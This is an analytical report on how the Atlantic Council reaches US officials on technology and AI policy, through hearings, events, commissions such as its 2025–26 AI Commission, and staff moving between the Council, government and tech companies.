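# The Atlantic Council's influence on US technology and AI policy, and its revolving door with government

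## How the Atlantic Council reaches US officials on technology

The Atlantic Council is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, DC, that works on international affairs and argues for close ties between the United States and its allies. It is a charity under US tax law and exempt from income tax. Rogers and Kempe (2026), in *The Atlantic Council at 65, the US at 250, and a mission*, trace the idea for it to July 24, 1961, when Secretary of State Dean Rusk called a group of statesmen to the State Department and urged them to create a single independent voice in support of the transatlantic alliance. The Council existed by the end of that year, and President John F. Kennedy attended its first gala dinner in 1963.

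In May 2024, the Council grouped its technology work into five efforts called the Atlantic Council Technology Programs. In the founding press release, the Atlantic Council (2024) mentioned AI in the work of two of them. The GeoTech Center studies AI alongside data, space and climate, and the Council later named its AI Commission after it. The Capacity Building Initiative brings together the Council's training courses, including AI Connect, whose first two rounds included 300 policymakers from more than 70 countries. The Digital Forensic Research Lab investigates the manipulation of information online. The Cyber Statecraft Initiative works on the security of the internet and computing systems, and the Democracy + Tech Initiative studies how the funding, design and governance of technology affect open societies. AI is clearly relevant to these three as well, though the Council described no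 AI projects for them in the release. The Atlantic Council still listed all five programs in November 2026.

*Access* is the opportunity to put a view to officials, for example at a hearing, an event or a private briefing. *Influence* is a change in what officials decide that would not have happened without the Council. Access does not prove influence, but it is easier to document because it leaves transcripts and guest lists, while influence mostly leaves no record. If a Council fellow recommends a rule to a committee and Congress then passes it, the chair may have picked that fellow because the chair already favored the rule, or a dozen other groups may have asked for the same thing. In either case, Congress would have passed the rule without the fellow's recommendation.

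### Testimony before Congress

On a House committee, the majority party's chair and staff choose most of the witnesses. House rules let the minority call witnesses too, and in practice it usually gets one per panel. Both sides want witnesses who know the subject and tend to want ones who will help their case. An invitation therefore shows that someone on the committee thought the witness useful, but it is weak evidence that anyone there was undecided.

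The House asks nongovernment witnesses to fill in a Truth in Testimony form, and knowingly giving false information on it is a crime. The copy that Joseloff, a corporate lawyer, filed in July 2025 (*Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*) includes the text of the rule behind the form. Witnesses must state whether they speak for themselves or for an organization. They must list any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments related to the hearing's subject that they or "an entity represented by the witness" received in the past 36 months. They must also name any organization with an interest in the subject that they serve as a director, officer or adviser.

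The rule does not require witnesses to disclose corporate donors. A witness must report an organization's grants only when representing it, so a fellow who testifies in a personal capacity can leave out the think tank's grants. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it calls an overly militarized foreign policy, calls this a loophole in its study of think tank funding, *Big Ideas and Big Money*, and wants Congress to close it. The study also found that witnesses often fill in the forms inaccurately and sometimes do not file them. Senate committees have no equivalent form.

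The Atlantic Council's own list of who has testified shows ten appearances between January 2025 and August 2026, half of them before the House Financial Services Committee or its subcommittees. An earlier version of the list goes back to April 2024 and adds five more. Most of the fifteen concern the Middle East, Ukraine or China's power abroad, and none of the hearings had AI or cybersecurity in its title. The table below lists the appearances that touch on technology and a House Intelligence roundtable reported in the Atlantic Council's *Eftimiades testified at the National Intelligence Enterprise Subcommittee* (2026).

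| Date | Council witness | Body | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sarah Bauerle Danzman (in writing) | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | US investment in China |
| May 2024 | Pepe Zhang | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Trade, investment and technology |
| March 2025 | Carole House | House Financial Services | Stablecoins and a central bank digital currency |
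| June 2025 | Carole House | House Financial Services | Regulation of digital assets |
| July 2025 | Sarah Bauerle Danzman | House Financial Services subcommittee | Investment security, including AI and chips |
| May 2026 | Carole House | House Financial Services subcommittee | Rules against financial crime |
| June 2026 | Nicholas Eftimiades | House Intelligence subcommittee | China's reach into US critical infrastructure |

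This is a minimum count, because the Council filed the Eftimiades appearance under news rather than testimony, and the older version of the list lacks three early 2025 appearances found in the newer one. Still, for an organization with five technology programs, it is a little surprising that its technology witnesses have mostly been specialists in finance and investment, and that the list connects none of them with the Technology Programs.

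House committees have had many sources of witnesses on cybersecurity and AI besides the Atlantic Council. In *Defense through Offense*, Harding (2026) testified on US cyber capabilities for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The witnesses at a hearing on AI and cybersecurity came from Google, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, a security startup and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (Tech Policy Press, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Two hearings are limited evidence by themselves, but they suggest the same conclusion as the Council's list.

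### One hearing in detail

On July 16, 2025, a House Financial Services subcommittee met to discuss the security of investment into and out of the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. The Outbound Investment Security Program, which the Biden administration set up at the Treasury, requires American investors to report some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and forbids others.

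The four witnesses were the head of a trade group for foreign-owned companies, two advisers from corporate law firms, and Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a professor at Indiana University. She is also a nonresident fellow of the Council, which means she holds a Council title but works mainly elsewhere.

The House Financial Services Committee's *U.S. Policy on Investment Security* (2025), the official transcript, does not identify the party that proposed Bauerle Danzman, and she thanked both the Republican chairman, Warren Davidson, and the senior Democrat, Joyce Beatty. Beatty put her first question to Bauerle Danzman and later sent written questions to her alone, while French Hill, the Republican chairman of the full committee, sent his to the two law firm advisers. This suggests that the Democrats proposed her, but does not prove it.

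She said investment rules should be clear, consistent, contained, collaborative and curious. She proposed that Congress limit outbound investment only in technologies where the United States is ahead, since American investors can bring knowledge home from places that are ahead of them. She also wanted Congress to stop CFIUS from expanding into general economic policy. The Treasury, she said, should publish how it grants exceptions to its bans, so that well-connected firms get no special treatment, and the government should regularly weigh each policy's costs against its benefits and reverse those that fail. Her longer written statement, which the Council published as *Dr. Sarah Bauerle Danzman testifies before the House Committee on Financial Services* (2025), also warned that unilateral financial sanctions on outbound investment were "likely to backfire," a sentence she left out of her five-minute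 oral version.

She told the subcommittee at the start that she was an Atlantic Council fellow and that her views were her own. In writing, she also disclosed her year as a CFIUS staff member at the State Department and her ties to the Council on Foreign Relations. Her statement did not discuss who funds the Atlantic Council, and the House rule did not require her to. Davidson introduced her only as an Indiana professor, and the official witness list has her under the university. A count of Atlantic Council witnesses by official affiliation would therefore miss her, although the Council includes her testimony in its own list.

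Members of both parties used Bauerle Danzman's principle of consistency to support what they already thought. Beatty asked about President Trump's handling of prominent CFIUS cases, and Bauerle Danzman replied that national security "is not a bargaining chip in any trade negotiation." Andy Barr, a Republican, then applied the same principle to the Biden administration, which he accused of politicizing a Japanese company's bid for U.S. Steel.

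Bill Foster, a Democrat and former national laboratory scientist, suggested that a lack of technology, rather than money, held back China's chipmakers. She explained that this was why the outbound program focused on direct and venture investment, where investors provide know-how as well as capital, and excluded ordinary portfolio investment.

It is unclear whether her testimony changed the law. Before any witness spoke, Davidson had called for an outbound investment bill "with severe sanctions," nearly the opposite of her written advice. Barr had already introduced a bill combining sanctions with limits on particular technologies. In November, FDD Action's *Coalition Letter in Support of Outbound Investment Restrictions to China* (2025) urged congressional leaders to back outbound limits in the annual defense bill, and Congress included such limits in December. The law therefore had enough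 sponsors and lobbyists without her. Any influence she had would be in the details, such as a narrower list of technologies or a weaker sanctions clause that members adopted because of what she told them. The transcript contains no sign of that, but members and their staff settle the wording of bills elsewhere, so a transcript would be unlikely to show it.

### How the Council compares with other think tanks

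The Quincy Institute analyzed House hearings over two Congresses and found that CSIS supplied more witnesses than any other think tank. It also found that 34% of think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024 came from institutions that disclose no donors. Institutions that accept money from foreign governments supplied 89% of the committee's think tank witnesses, and those that accept money from the hundred largest defense companies supplied 79%.

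These figures are limited evidence about the Council. CSIS ranked first, but Quincy published no count of Council witnesses in that study, so the Council could rank anywhere from second down. The 34% does not include the Council, which publishes a yearly donor list. The two larger groups include the Council but also most of its rivals, so they cannot explain why a committee would choose it over another think tank. The Council's technology witnesses have mainly appeared before committees other than House Foreign Affairs. Quincy also cautions that its funding data do not imply causation.

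### Events, and the Pentagon's limits on them

Hearings are the most visible form of access but probably a small part of it. In the annual report, Rogers and Kempe, the Council's chairman and president, write that in 2025 the Council organized briefings, roundtables and public events with senior officials of the new Trump administration, as it had with the previous twelve administrations. Technology is a regular subject. The Council advertised *Transatlantic digital relations* (2026), an autumn event, as a discussion of digital sovereignty, security and competitiveness among senior American and European policymakers.

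Two Pentagon statements from 2025 help show what hosts and officials each gain from think-tank events. In July, chief spokesman Sean Parnell announced that staff would vet every event to which defense officials were invited. According to Bertuca (2025), in *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events*, the Pentagon wanted to avoid "lending its name and credibility" to organizations at odds with the administration's values. An official on stage makes the host look important, including to donors. The official gains an audience. A September 15 Pentagon memo, described in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), favored events with "broad audiences" and cited the value of letting personnel hear a wide range of perspectives. Officials can also try out a policy on people who know the subject before committing to it.

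The Pentagon's limits on think tank events applied to the Council, although the Pentagon did not single it out. Fox News' *Pentagon freezes out DC think tanks* reported that participation in all think tank events was suspended until further notice. The September memo replaced the suspension with an approval process. Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, a Turkish outlet's account of Politico's reporting, adds that the process covers every event the US government does not organize and that the memo does not list banned events. Officials may still accept the Council's invitations, but they need permission, and the department has wide discretion to refuse.

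The Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), a February memo from the Pentagon under its new name, made a further cut that did name the Council. It canceled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions, including two at the Council, four at CSIS and two at the Brookings Institution. Each year the military sends some senior officers to study at universities and think tanks instead of a war college, which gives their hosts a year of daily contact with people on their way to higher command. The department was clearly withdrawing from a whole class of institutions, so the cut is weak evidence of its opinion of the Council in particular.

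The approval process still seems to be in force. At a security conference in Halifax in November 2026, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, discussed a new memo restricting military contacts with Canada. Relying on his delegation's Pentagon liaison, he said that officials must "get permission before they come in and do think tanks" and that he expected no real change from the past year or year and a half (ABC News, *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks*, 2026). All of these rules apply only to the Pentagon, so they matter most for the Council's work on defense and cybersecurity. They do not stop officials at Commerce, the Treasury or the White House from accepting an invitation on AI.

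### Published commentary

The easiest way for the Council to reach officials is to publish an article. It runs a series called *Fast Thinking* for quick reactions to breaking news and another, *GeoTech Cues*, for technology. In November 2026, *GeoTech Cues* published a piece by Olivia Torres and Angel Ortega on what the rest of Latin America can learn from Brazil and Peru about regulating AI. Any official can read such an article, but there is usually no way to tell whether one did.

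The July 2025 hearing is a rare exception. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district takes in much of Silicon Valley, told Bauerle Danzman that a colleague of hers at the Council had written in February about a Trump memorandum's limits on cross-border investment, and he asked whether she had other concerns to add. Somebody in his office had evidently read the piece. But the House Financial Services Committee transcript shows that he had begun his five minutes with an older source of pressure, people in his district who were frustrated with CFIUS and wanted it reformed.

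## What its commissions recommended and what government did

The Council's most ambitious way of reaching officials is the commission, a panel of prominent people who lend their names and advice to a report. Commissions are useful for studying the Council's influence because they publish specific recommendations that can be compared with later laws and executive orders.

### How the AI Commission worked

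The AI Commission worked from October 2025 to June 2026. The Atlantic Council (2025) announced it in November 2025 as the GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission examined US competitiveness in innovation, supply chains, energy, talent, alliances, and the government's use and oversight of AI.

Four sitting members of Congress served as honorary co-chairs of the commission: Senators Todd Young (Republican) and John Hickenlooper (Democrat), and Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Suzan DelBene (Democrat). Each supplied a quotation for the announcement. In the final report, the Council thanked them for guidance that shaped it but did not describe what they contributed.

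The working members were two co-chairs and 19 commissioners. One co-chair, Ron Ash, runs Accenture Federal Services, which sells technology services to US agencies. The other, Kemba Walden, heads the Paladin Global Institute and sits on the Council's board. Three of the 21 members represented the Council. Of the 18 from outside organizations, 14 worked for technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Anthropic. The membership list includes nobody from a university, although the Council wrote that the commission brought together leaders from government, industry and academia.

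At least six commissioners worked in government affairs, external affairs or public policy. Their employers could already reach Congress and the agencies, so officials would probably have heard many of the same views without a commission.

Thirteen Atlantic Council staff members and contributors, not the commission's outside members, wrote the ten chapters of the Council's report *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). Graham Brookie, who runs the Council's Technology Programs, was a commissioner and the commission's executive director. He was also one of the report's three editors and co-wrote three chapters.

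The Atlantic Council attributes the findings to the commission's collective deliberations and not to any individual member or institution. It adds on the commission's web page, *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, that the findings are not an endorsement by all commissioners or their organizations. A company can therefore take part without backing every recommendation, and an official who reads the proposal for a new visa cannot tell whether Google, Anthropic, or only the staff who wrote the chapter wanted it.

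### The launch

The Council presented the report at its headquarters on June 1, 2026. The program, the Atlantic Council's *How the US and allies can win the AI era* (2026), lists an assistant director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) on a panel about talent and innovation. It also lists a 15-minute conversation between Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, and the Council's president, and a half-hour session with Young and Hickenlooper on the view from Congress. The Council advertised that the commissioners' companies made up roughly a quarter of the US stock market.

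The event is strong evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, partly because the officials came to speak and partly because the commission supported work their agencies were already doing. The commission wanted more money for an NSF-backed program that gives researchers computing power, and it wanted to build on Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that coordinates chip and mineral supply chains with allies.

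### Four questions about influence

When a government does something that a commission recommended, four questions help to separate influence from coincidence.

1. **Was the proposal new?** If other people had already made it, officials could have taken it from them.
2. **Did it come before the decision?** A published recommendation cannot cause a decision that officials have already made, although commissioners may have argued for it in private first.
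3. **Did the decision-makers cite it?** A mention by a bill's sponsor, a committee or an agency is the best public evidence that somebody used the work.
4. **Would they probably have acted anyway?** This matters most and is the hardest to answer, because it requires a judgment about what would have happened without the commission.

Even when a proposal is old, joint support from large companies may lead Congress to fund a program that is short of money sooner. The AI Commission claimed roughly this role. It called its recommendations "directional rather than prescriptive" and meant them to build on and accelerate what the government was already doing.

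### The AI Commission's proposals

The report contains about 65 recommendations, including some on chips and networking, which several commissioners' companies sell. The table compares seven of its proposals with earlier ones.

| Proposal | What existed before | What the commission added |
|---|---|---|
| A center where companies and government share warnings of threats to AI systems | The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 | Support and a call for resources |
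| A federal hub for research on AI and jobs | The AI Action Plan | A quarterly report on AI's effects on work |
| $32 billion a year for nondefense AI research | The National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Support |
| Money for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power | A pilot program and a federal task force's $2.6 billion plan | Support |
| A national AI scorecard | Separate measures by federal agencies and universities | One set of indicators for the whole country |
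| A visa for AI innovators | The O-1 visa for extraordinary ability, and a 2021 proposal for an emerging-technology visa | A category for AI alone, with a direct path to permanent residence |
| A "national interest designation" for AI | An existing national interest waiver for some skilled immigrants | One legal status covering visas, fellowships and coordination between agencies |

The commission credited the threat-sharing center and the jobs research hub to the AI Action Plan, so neither was a new proposal. If the administration completes them, the commission could have affected at most their speed or budget. The quarterly jobs report is a more specific addition, though the commission noted that a bill already before Congress would require a related assessment of who gains and who loses from AI.

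The $32 billion target is older still. The National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018, wanted the government to double nondefense AI research funding every year until it reached that amount. Young, an honorary co-chair of the AI Commission, endorsed the same figure in May 2024, well before that commission existed, as one of four senators leading a bipartisan group on AI. Federal funding for AI research has stayed at about $3.3 billion a year for four years. Since an official commission and a group of senators had already failed to get the increase, it is doubtful that another endorsement would be decisive.

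The commission's more distinctive proposal was a scorecard, a single set of indicators covering public trust and the six areas it had studied. The commission complained that policymakers must piece together a picture of US competitiveness from Census surveys, agencies' lists of their AI projects, Stanford University's yearly AI Index and other sources. The scorecard would separate early warnings, such as growing delays in connecting new power supplies, from results that appear later, such as gains in productivity. Most of the data already exist, so the new part is the combination. But the commission did not assign the scorecard to a particular agency, so it would be hard to tell whether, for example, a White House web page with five statistics counted as adoption.

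The National Security Commission on AI had already proposed a visa for emerging technologies generally. The AI Commission's version would, unusually, cover experts in AI governance as well as researchers and developers, and would ask for less evidence from people early in their careers. A bill that simply created a technology visa would be weak evidence that its drafters had read the report, but copying these details would be fairly good evidence.

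Taken as a package, the national interest designation seems the most original of the three. Its main practical effect, however, would be faster processing of AI-related visa petitions, which extends an idea already in immigration law. Congress would have to enact both the designation and the visa. Immigration bills often take years, so the six months between the launch and December 2026 are too short to judge either by its results.

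Other recommendations are too broad to test. For example, the commission asked the government to develop approaches to governance that balance innovation, security and strategic influence, a request that almost any AI policy could satisfy.

### The 2020–21 GeoTech Commission

The Council set up an earlier commission, the GeoTech Commission, in 2020. It released the commission's report on May 26, 2021, after 14 months of work supported by Accenture Federal Services and Amazon Web Services (Atlantic Council, 2021). The commission continued after the report and met in June 2022 (Atlantic Council, 2022). Its honorary co-chairs were Senators Mark Warner and Rob Portman and Representatives Michael McCaul and DelBene, who later took the same role on the AI Commission.

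In a review of its GeoTech Center's work that year, the Atlantic Council said the commission's report was hand-delivered to President Joe Biden and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

**Chip manufacturing.** The commission wanted the United States to invest in a secure supply of semiconductors, and in August 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion for the industry. The commission may have helped build support for the money, but it did not originate the policy. McCaul had introduced the CHIPS for America Act in June 2020, and Warner was a leading sponsor of the Senate version. Congress wrote the bill's main provisions into the annual defense act that became law in January 2021, almost five months before the commission reported. In his letter on the report, McCaul thanked the commission for supporting his bill, according to the Atlantic Council's summary, *Representative Michael T. McCaul on ensuring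 a future where technology is harnessed* (2021).

The first recommendation in the Atlantic Council's *Report of the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies* (2021) was that the administration write a long-term technology strategy to protect national and economic security, with yearly reviews by Congress. The text of the United States Innovation and Competition Act that Senate Democrats posted has a closely matching section, which requires a strategy on economic security, science, research and innovation to support the national security strategy. The Senate passed the bill on June 8, 2021, and Congress enacted a version of the requirement in 2022.

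The timing weakens any claim that the commission influenced the bill. The Senate voted 13 days after the commission's launch, and senators had written most of the bill before then. The commission also cited an earlier version of the bill, the Endless Frontier Act, in a footnote to its recommendation. Warner and Portman could have carried ideas from the commission into the Senate's drafting, but the commission is at least as likely to have taken ideas from the Senate.

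The commission asked Congress for a national data privacy standard that would require express consent and independent audits and override inconsistent state laws. In the same chapter, it summarized a bill with those features that DelBene had already put forward. Congress did not enact the proposal as a general privacy law. Five years later, the AI Commission said AI policy should not repeat the problems of privacy regulation.

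Portman's experience was similar. The commission noted that his bill for a national AI strategy had already become law. In his letter about the report, which the Atlantic Council described in *Senator Rob Portman on ensuring the United States continues its tradition* (2021), he expressed hope in the National AI Initiative. Politicians are likely to lend their names to a commission that agrees with them, and its staff have good reason to mention those politicians' bills. Some recommendations will then match later laws because the honorary co-chairs were already working to pass them.

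### The defense innovation commission

The Council has made its most detailed claims of success about the Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption, which is outside its Technology Programs. The Council set up the commission in the summer of 2022 to help the Pentagon adopt new technology faster, according to its *Introducing the Commission on Defense Innovation* (2024). The commission's first proposals appeared in *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption interim report* (Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani, 2023), published on April 12, 2023. The final report, with ten recommendations, followed in January 2024.

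In October 2024 the commission's executive director summarized its progress in a slide presentation, the Atlantic Council's *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (2024). Three slides on "implementation" list 20 items. On inspection, many of them are not adopted proposals:

- Two carry the note "Not in final bill."
- Three report only that another commission, which Congress had created to reform Pentagon budgeting, recommended the same thing. Ellen Lord and Peter Levine were members of both.
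- A $1 billion fund in a House subcommittee's bill appears twice, under two different recommendations.
- Several record that Congress or one of its committees asked for a briefing or a study.

In the first week of April 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, would report directly to him. The commission recommended the same change, but it published nothing until about a week later, so its published recommendation could not have caused his decision. Commissioners may have urged it on him privately.

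Three items refer to the annual defense authorization act without mentioning a committee's draft or a failed provision. One is a required briefing, and another gives no section number. The third is specific enough to check. In it, the presentation credits Section 811 with modernizing how the Pentagon sets requirements for new equipment. The statute supports this, since Section 811 of the act for fiscal year 2024 orders the department to streamline that process and to revise the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the procedures behind it.

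The timing fits too, since Biden signed the act in December 2023, eight months after the interim report. But the proposal was not new. Critics had called the process too slow for years, and Section 811 does not mention the commission, so Congress might well have acted without it. Federal News Network reported in January 2024 that the commission still expected changes to the requirements system to be particularly hard to adopt. In August 2025 the Pentagon, under a new administration, decided to abolish the system. The commission was probably one of many advocates for the change, so its contribution, though real, is hard to measure.

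The Atlantic Council's *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption tracker* (2024), its public record of the same commission, uses more careful wording. It accurately describes many government actions as "consistent with" the recommendations, without claiming that the recommendations caused them.

A think tank's own count of its adopted proposals is likely to overstate its effect. The staff who compile it want to show donors and members that the work mattered, and they look for policies that match the proposals rather than for other explanations of those policies. Broad recommendations match many events, and long lists produce some matches by chance. The AI Commission made about 65 recommendations in a field as busy as AI policy, so government action will match some of them even if no official reads the report.

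### When nobody cites a commission

Public citations have the opposite weakness of missing some real influence. Statutes rarely name the people who suggested them. A congressional aide can copy a paragraph from a report into a draft bill without telling anyone, and the bill's sponsor gains little by naming a think tank whose donors might attract questions. A commission may also persuade an agency to drop a bad idea, which leaves no new rule to trace.

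The effects of private briefings are even harder to trace. In its review of 2021, the Council wrote that another GeoTech Center paper, on international technology standards, had led to a briefing with the Department of Commerce. The department's staff had no obligation to record whether the briefing changed their plans.

Even the existing citations can be weak evidence of influence. The 2021 report appears in the record of a House hearing in September 2025, but only because Bray (2025), who had directed the commission, attached it to his written testimony. A citation by a committee member would be better evidence. Drafts of a bill from before and after a commission's briefing would be better still, if only the later draft contained the commission's wording. Congressional offices seldom release such drafts.

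## People who move between the Council, government and technology companies

The *revolving door* is the movement of people between government and the organizations that try to shape its policy. It could give the Council influence that doesn't show up in hearings or commission reports, because a former Council employee working at an agency can write policy instead of recommending it.

The type of Council position matters because full-time employees depend on the Council for their salaries, while a nonresident fellow who enters government is usually leaving a company or university as well. It also matters whether the government job concerned technology, and several of these jobs did not.

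| Person | Position at the Council | Government job | Did the job concern technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess deBlanc-Knowles | Full-time senior director | White House science office and National Science Foundation, before the Council | Yes, AI |
| Lloyd Whitman | Full-time, from 2022 | White House science office, before | Yes |
| Graham Brookie | Full-time, from 2017 | White House and National Security Council, before | Partly |
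| Thomas Bossert | Fellow with his own firm | White House homeland security adviser, from 2017 | Partly, cybersecurity |
| Rebecca Brocato | Nonresident fellow | National Security Council, from 2021 | No, relations with Congress |
| Emerson Brooking | Full-time fellow | Pentagon, 2022–23, on leave | Yes, cybersecurity |
| Christopher Skaluba | Full-time director | Pentagon's AI office, from 2024 | Yes |
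| Maia Hamin | Full-time associate director | US AI Safety Institute, on leave | Yes, AI |
| Nicholas Andersen | Nonresident fellow | Federal cybersecurity agency, from 2025 | Yes |
| Kemba Walden | Board member and commission co-chair | Acting National Cyber Director, 2023, before | Yes |
| Molly Montgomery | Commissioner | State Department, before | No, European affairs |

### From government to the Council

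Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles, who oversee the Technology Programs, both worked at the White House before joining the Council. Brookie's longest government job was advising the president's assistant for homeland security and counterterrorism, who also handles cybersecurity, according to *Graham Brookie*, a profile on the Digital Forensic Research Lab's site. He joined the Council in 2017, the same year Bossert left a Council fellowship to become the president's homeland security assistant.

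Whitman took over the GeoTech Center in June 2022. He had served in the White House science office under Presidents Obama and Trump and held senior posts at two federal science agencies. In the announcement, the Atlantic Council's president, Frederick Kempe, praised his ability to bridge the technology and federal policy communities. John Goodman, who then ran Accenture Federal Services and co-chaired the Council's first GeoTech Commission, hoped the appointment would help speed the government's adoption of new technology. Accenture Federal Services, a federal contractor, stood to gain from faster adoption.

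### One career in detail

Tess deBlanc-Knowles is the best example of how a policy can be traced through one person's career. The *Staff List* of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) includes her among its research staff. She then moved to the White House science office, where she co-chaired the task force that planned the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. She also led the 2023 update of the government's AI research plan, according to her Atlantic Council profile, *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*. Her last government job was special assistant for AI at the National Science Foundation, where she shaped the agency's AI investment strategy.

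Congress ordered the creation of the NAIRR Task Force in a 2020 law, out of concern that only rich companies and universities could afford frontier AI research. Its 12 members held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. The task force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed that several providers supply computing, data and training through a single portal. The plan would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources themselves, with $750 million of new investment every two years to keep them up to date. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) reported that deBlanc-Knowles called the plan a strong framework at the final vote but conceded that some elements "could be further fleshed out."

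At the Council, deBlanc-Knowles co-edited the AI Commission's report and wrote its chapter on innovation with a colleague, Ryan Pan. They urge the government to fund the research resource and cite the $2.6 billion plan, crediting the figure to a task force that Congress set up, without mentioning there that deBlanc-Knowles co-chaired it. They add that actual funding was about $30 million a year as of fiscal 2026, which is roughly 7% of the plan's yearly average. They also endorse the $32 billion research target of the National Security Commission on AI, where she had also worked. Her Council profile lists both jobs, so she was not hiding them, but a congressional aide reading the chapter could easily take the two citations for outside support.

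A policy can therefore be tied to her career, but she brought it from government to the Council. The research resource also has strong supporters in Congress. Representative Don Beyer helped lead a bipartisan bill to write it into law, and a House task force on AI recommended doing so, according to his statement in the Augusta Free Press' *House task force on AI releases first report of recommendations*. If Congress increases the funding, the Council will have been one advocate among many. It contributed by paying someone who knew the plan in detail and giving her a platform to keep arguing for it.

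### From the Council to government

Emerson Brooking had the most direct role in writing a government document. He took leave from a full-time fellowship on foreign manipulation of information to advise the Pentagon's policy office on cyber issues. According to DFRLab's *Emerson T. Brooking*, he was an author of the Defense Department's 2023 Cyber Strategy. The Pentagon published the strategy on September 12, 2023, and thirteen days later *Welcome to Cyber Realism* (Brooking and Lonergan, 2023) explained it to outside readers and noted its lack of "bold new buzzwords."

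Brooking helped write a Pentagon cyber strategy, which put him much closer to a decision than testifying would have. But he wrote as a Pentagon adviser, alongside others and under superiors who could change the text. The Pentagon had also issued cyber strategies in 2015 and 2018, and would almost certainly have produced another without him. A passage that came from his Council work, and that nobody else would have included, would be evidence of the Council's influence.

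The closest case on AI is Maia Hamin, an associate director of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative. She went on leave to work at the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DFRLab's *Maia Hamin* describes the move as an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and other governments. She had worked on the cybersecurity implications of AI at the Council, so she stayed in the same field. The profile does not describe her projects at the institute, so it does not link her to any specific policy. A later profile, the Atlantic Council's *Maia Hamin*, lists her as a former employee.

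Skaluba also took an AI job, but not because of any AI work at the Council. Axios' *Tech policy job news* (June 2024) reported that he had become executive director of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Cohen Group, a consulting firm he later joined, says in its profile *Christopher Skaluba* that he had run the Council's program on NATO for five years and before that had risen to the senior ranks of the Pentagon's civil service. The Pentagon may have wanted a manager who already knew the department.

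Bossert ran a consulting firm while he was a fellow at the Cyber Statecraft Initiative (FedScoop, *Trump’s pick for Homeland Security adviser is a cybersecurity expert*). His job as Trump's homeland security adviser included a lead role on cyber policy (FCW, *Trump taps Bush veteran as homeland security adviser* (2017)). But he had already been a national security aide to President George W. Bush, so he had little need for the Council to introduce him to Republican administrations. By July 2019 he was a Council fellow again, and the security startup Trinity Cyber hired him as its chief strategy officer (Edwards, *Tom Bossert Joins Trinity Cyber as Chief Strategy Officer* (2019)).

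In January 2021, the Atlantic Council (2021) congratulated four members of its "community" on their jobs in the Biden administration. One was Brocato, a nonresident fellow at the Digital Forensic Research Lab, who became the National Security Council's senior director for legislative affairs. The others were a board member, another nonresident fellow and Eric Ridge, the only full-time employee of the four. None of the four jobs was mainly about technology. Brookie said of Brocato, "we look forward to working with her in her new role."

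Nicholas Andersen is the clearest example of a technology specialist moving from the Council into the second Trump administration. He had held cybersecurity posts at the White House budget office and the Energy Department, and was chief operating officer of a consulting company, Invictus, while he was a nonresident fellow, according to the Atlantic Council's *Nicholas Andersen*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency appointed him to lead its cybersecurity division in 2025. He became the agency's acting director early the next year, according to Brown University (2026), where he had studied. Andrew Peek, a former nonresident fellow whose subjects did not include technology, has moved in both directions. After his fellowship on the Middle East, he served as the National Security Council's senior director for Europe and Russia, then returned to direct a Council initiative on resilience,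 as the Atlantic Council announced.

### From government to companies and Council commissions

Kemba Walden, co-chair of the AI Commission, has worked at the White House, two federal departments, two law firms and Microsoft, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kemba Eneas Walden*. She joined the Office of the National Cyber Director in June 2022 and contributed substantially to the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 (Paladin Capital Group's *Kemba Walden*). She was the office's acting director from February 2023 until she resigned that November (MeriTalk's *Kemba Walden Heading Paladin Global Institute*). In January 2024 Paladin Capital Group, which invests in cybersecurity and AI companies, made her president of its new institute for research and advocacy (Paladin Capital Group, 2024).

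Montgomery was a deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's bureau for Europe before she became a director of public policy at Meta. Her government job gave her contacts and diplomatic experience more than knowledge of AI. When the Atlantic Council launched the commission, it listed both women by their current positions, without mentioning that they had recently been officials. It listed every other member the same way, including Sarah Heck of Anthropic.

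Company employees can also hold Council titles without joining a commission. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, helps lead national security policy at OpenAI and is a nonresident fellow at the Council's Scowcroft Center, according to *Caroline Zier*, a profile from LCWINS, a network for women in national security. If she writes under the Council's name alone, readers may not realize that an AI company pays her.

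### What the ethics rules cover

Federal rules restrict moves in both directions. For a year after joining the government, officials should generally stay out of contracts, grants, investigations and similar matters in which a recent employer is a party, if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Their agency can permit them to take part. Section 208 of the federal criminal code also bars officials from working on particular matters that would affect their own finances or those of an organization that still employs them, such as one they are on leave from.

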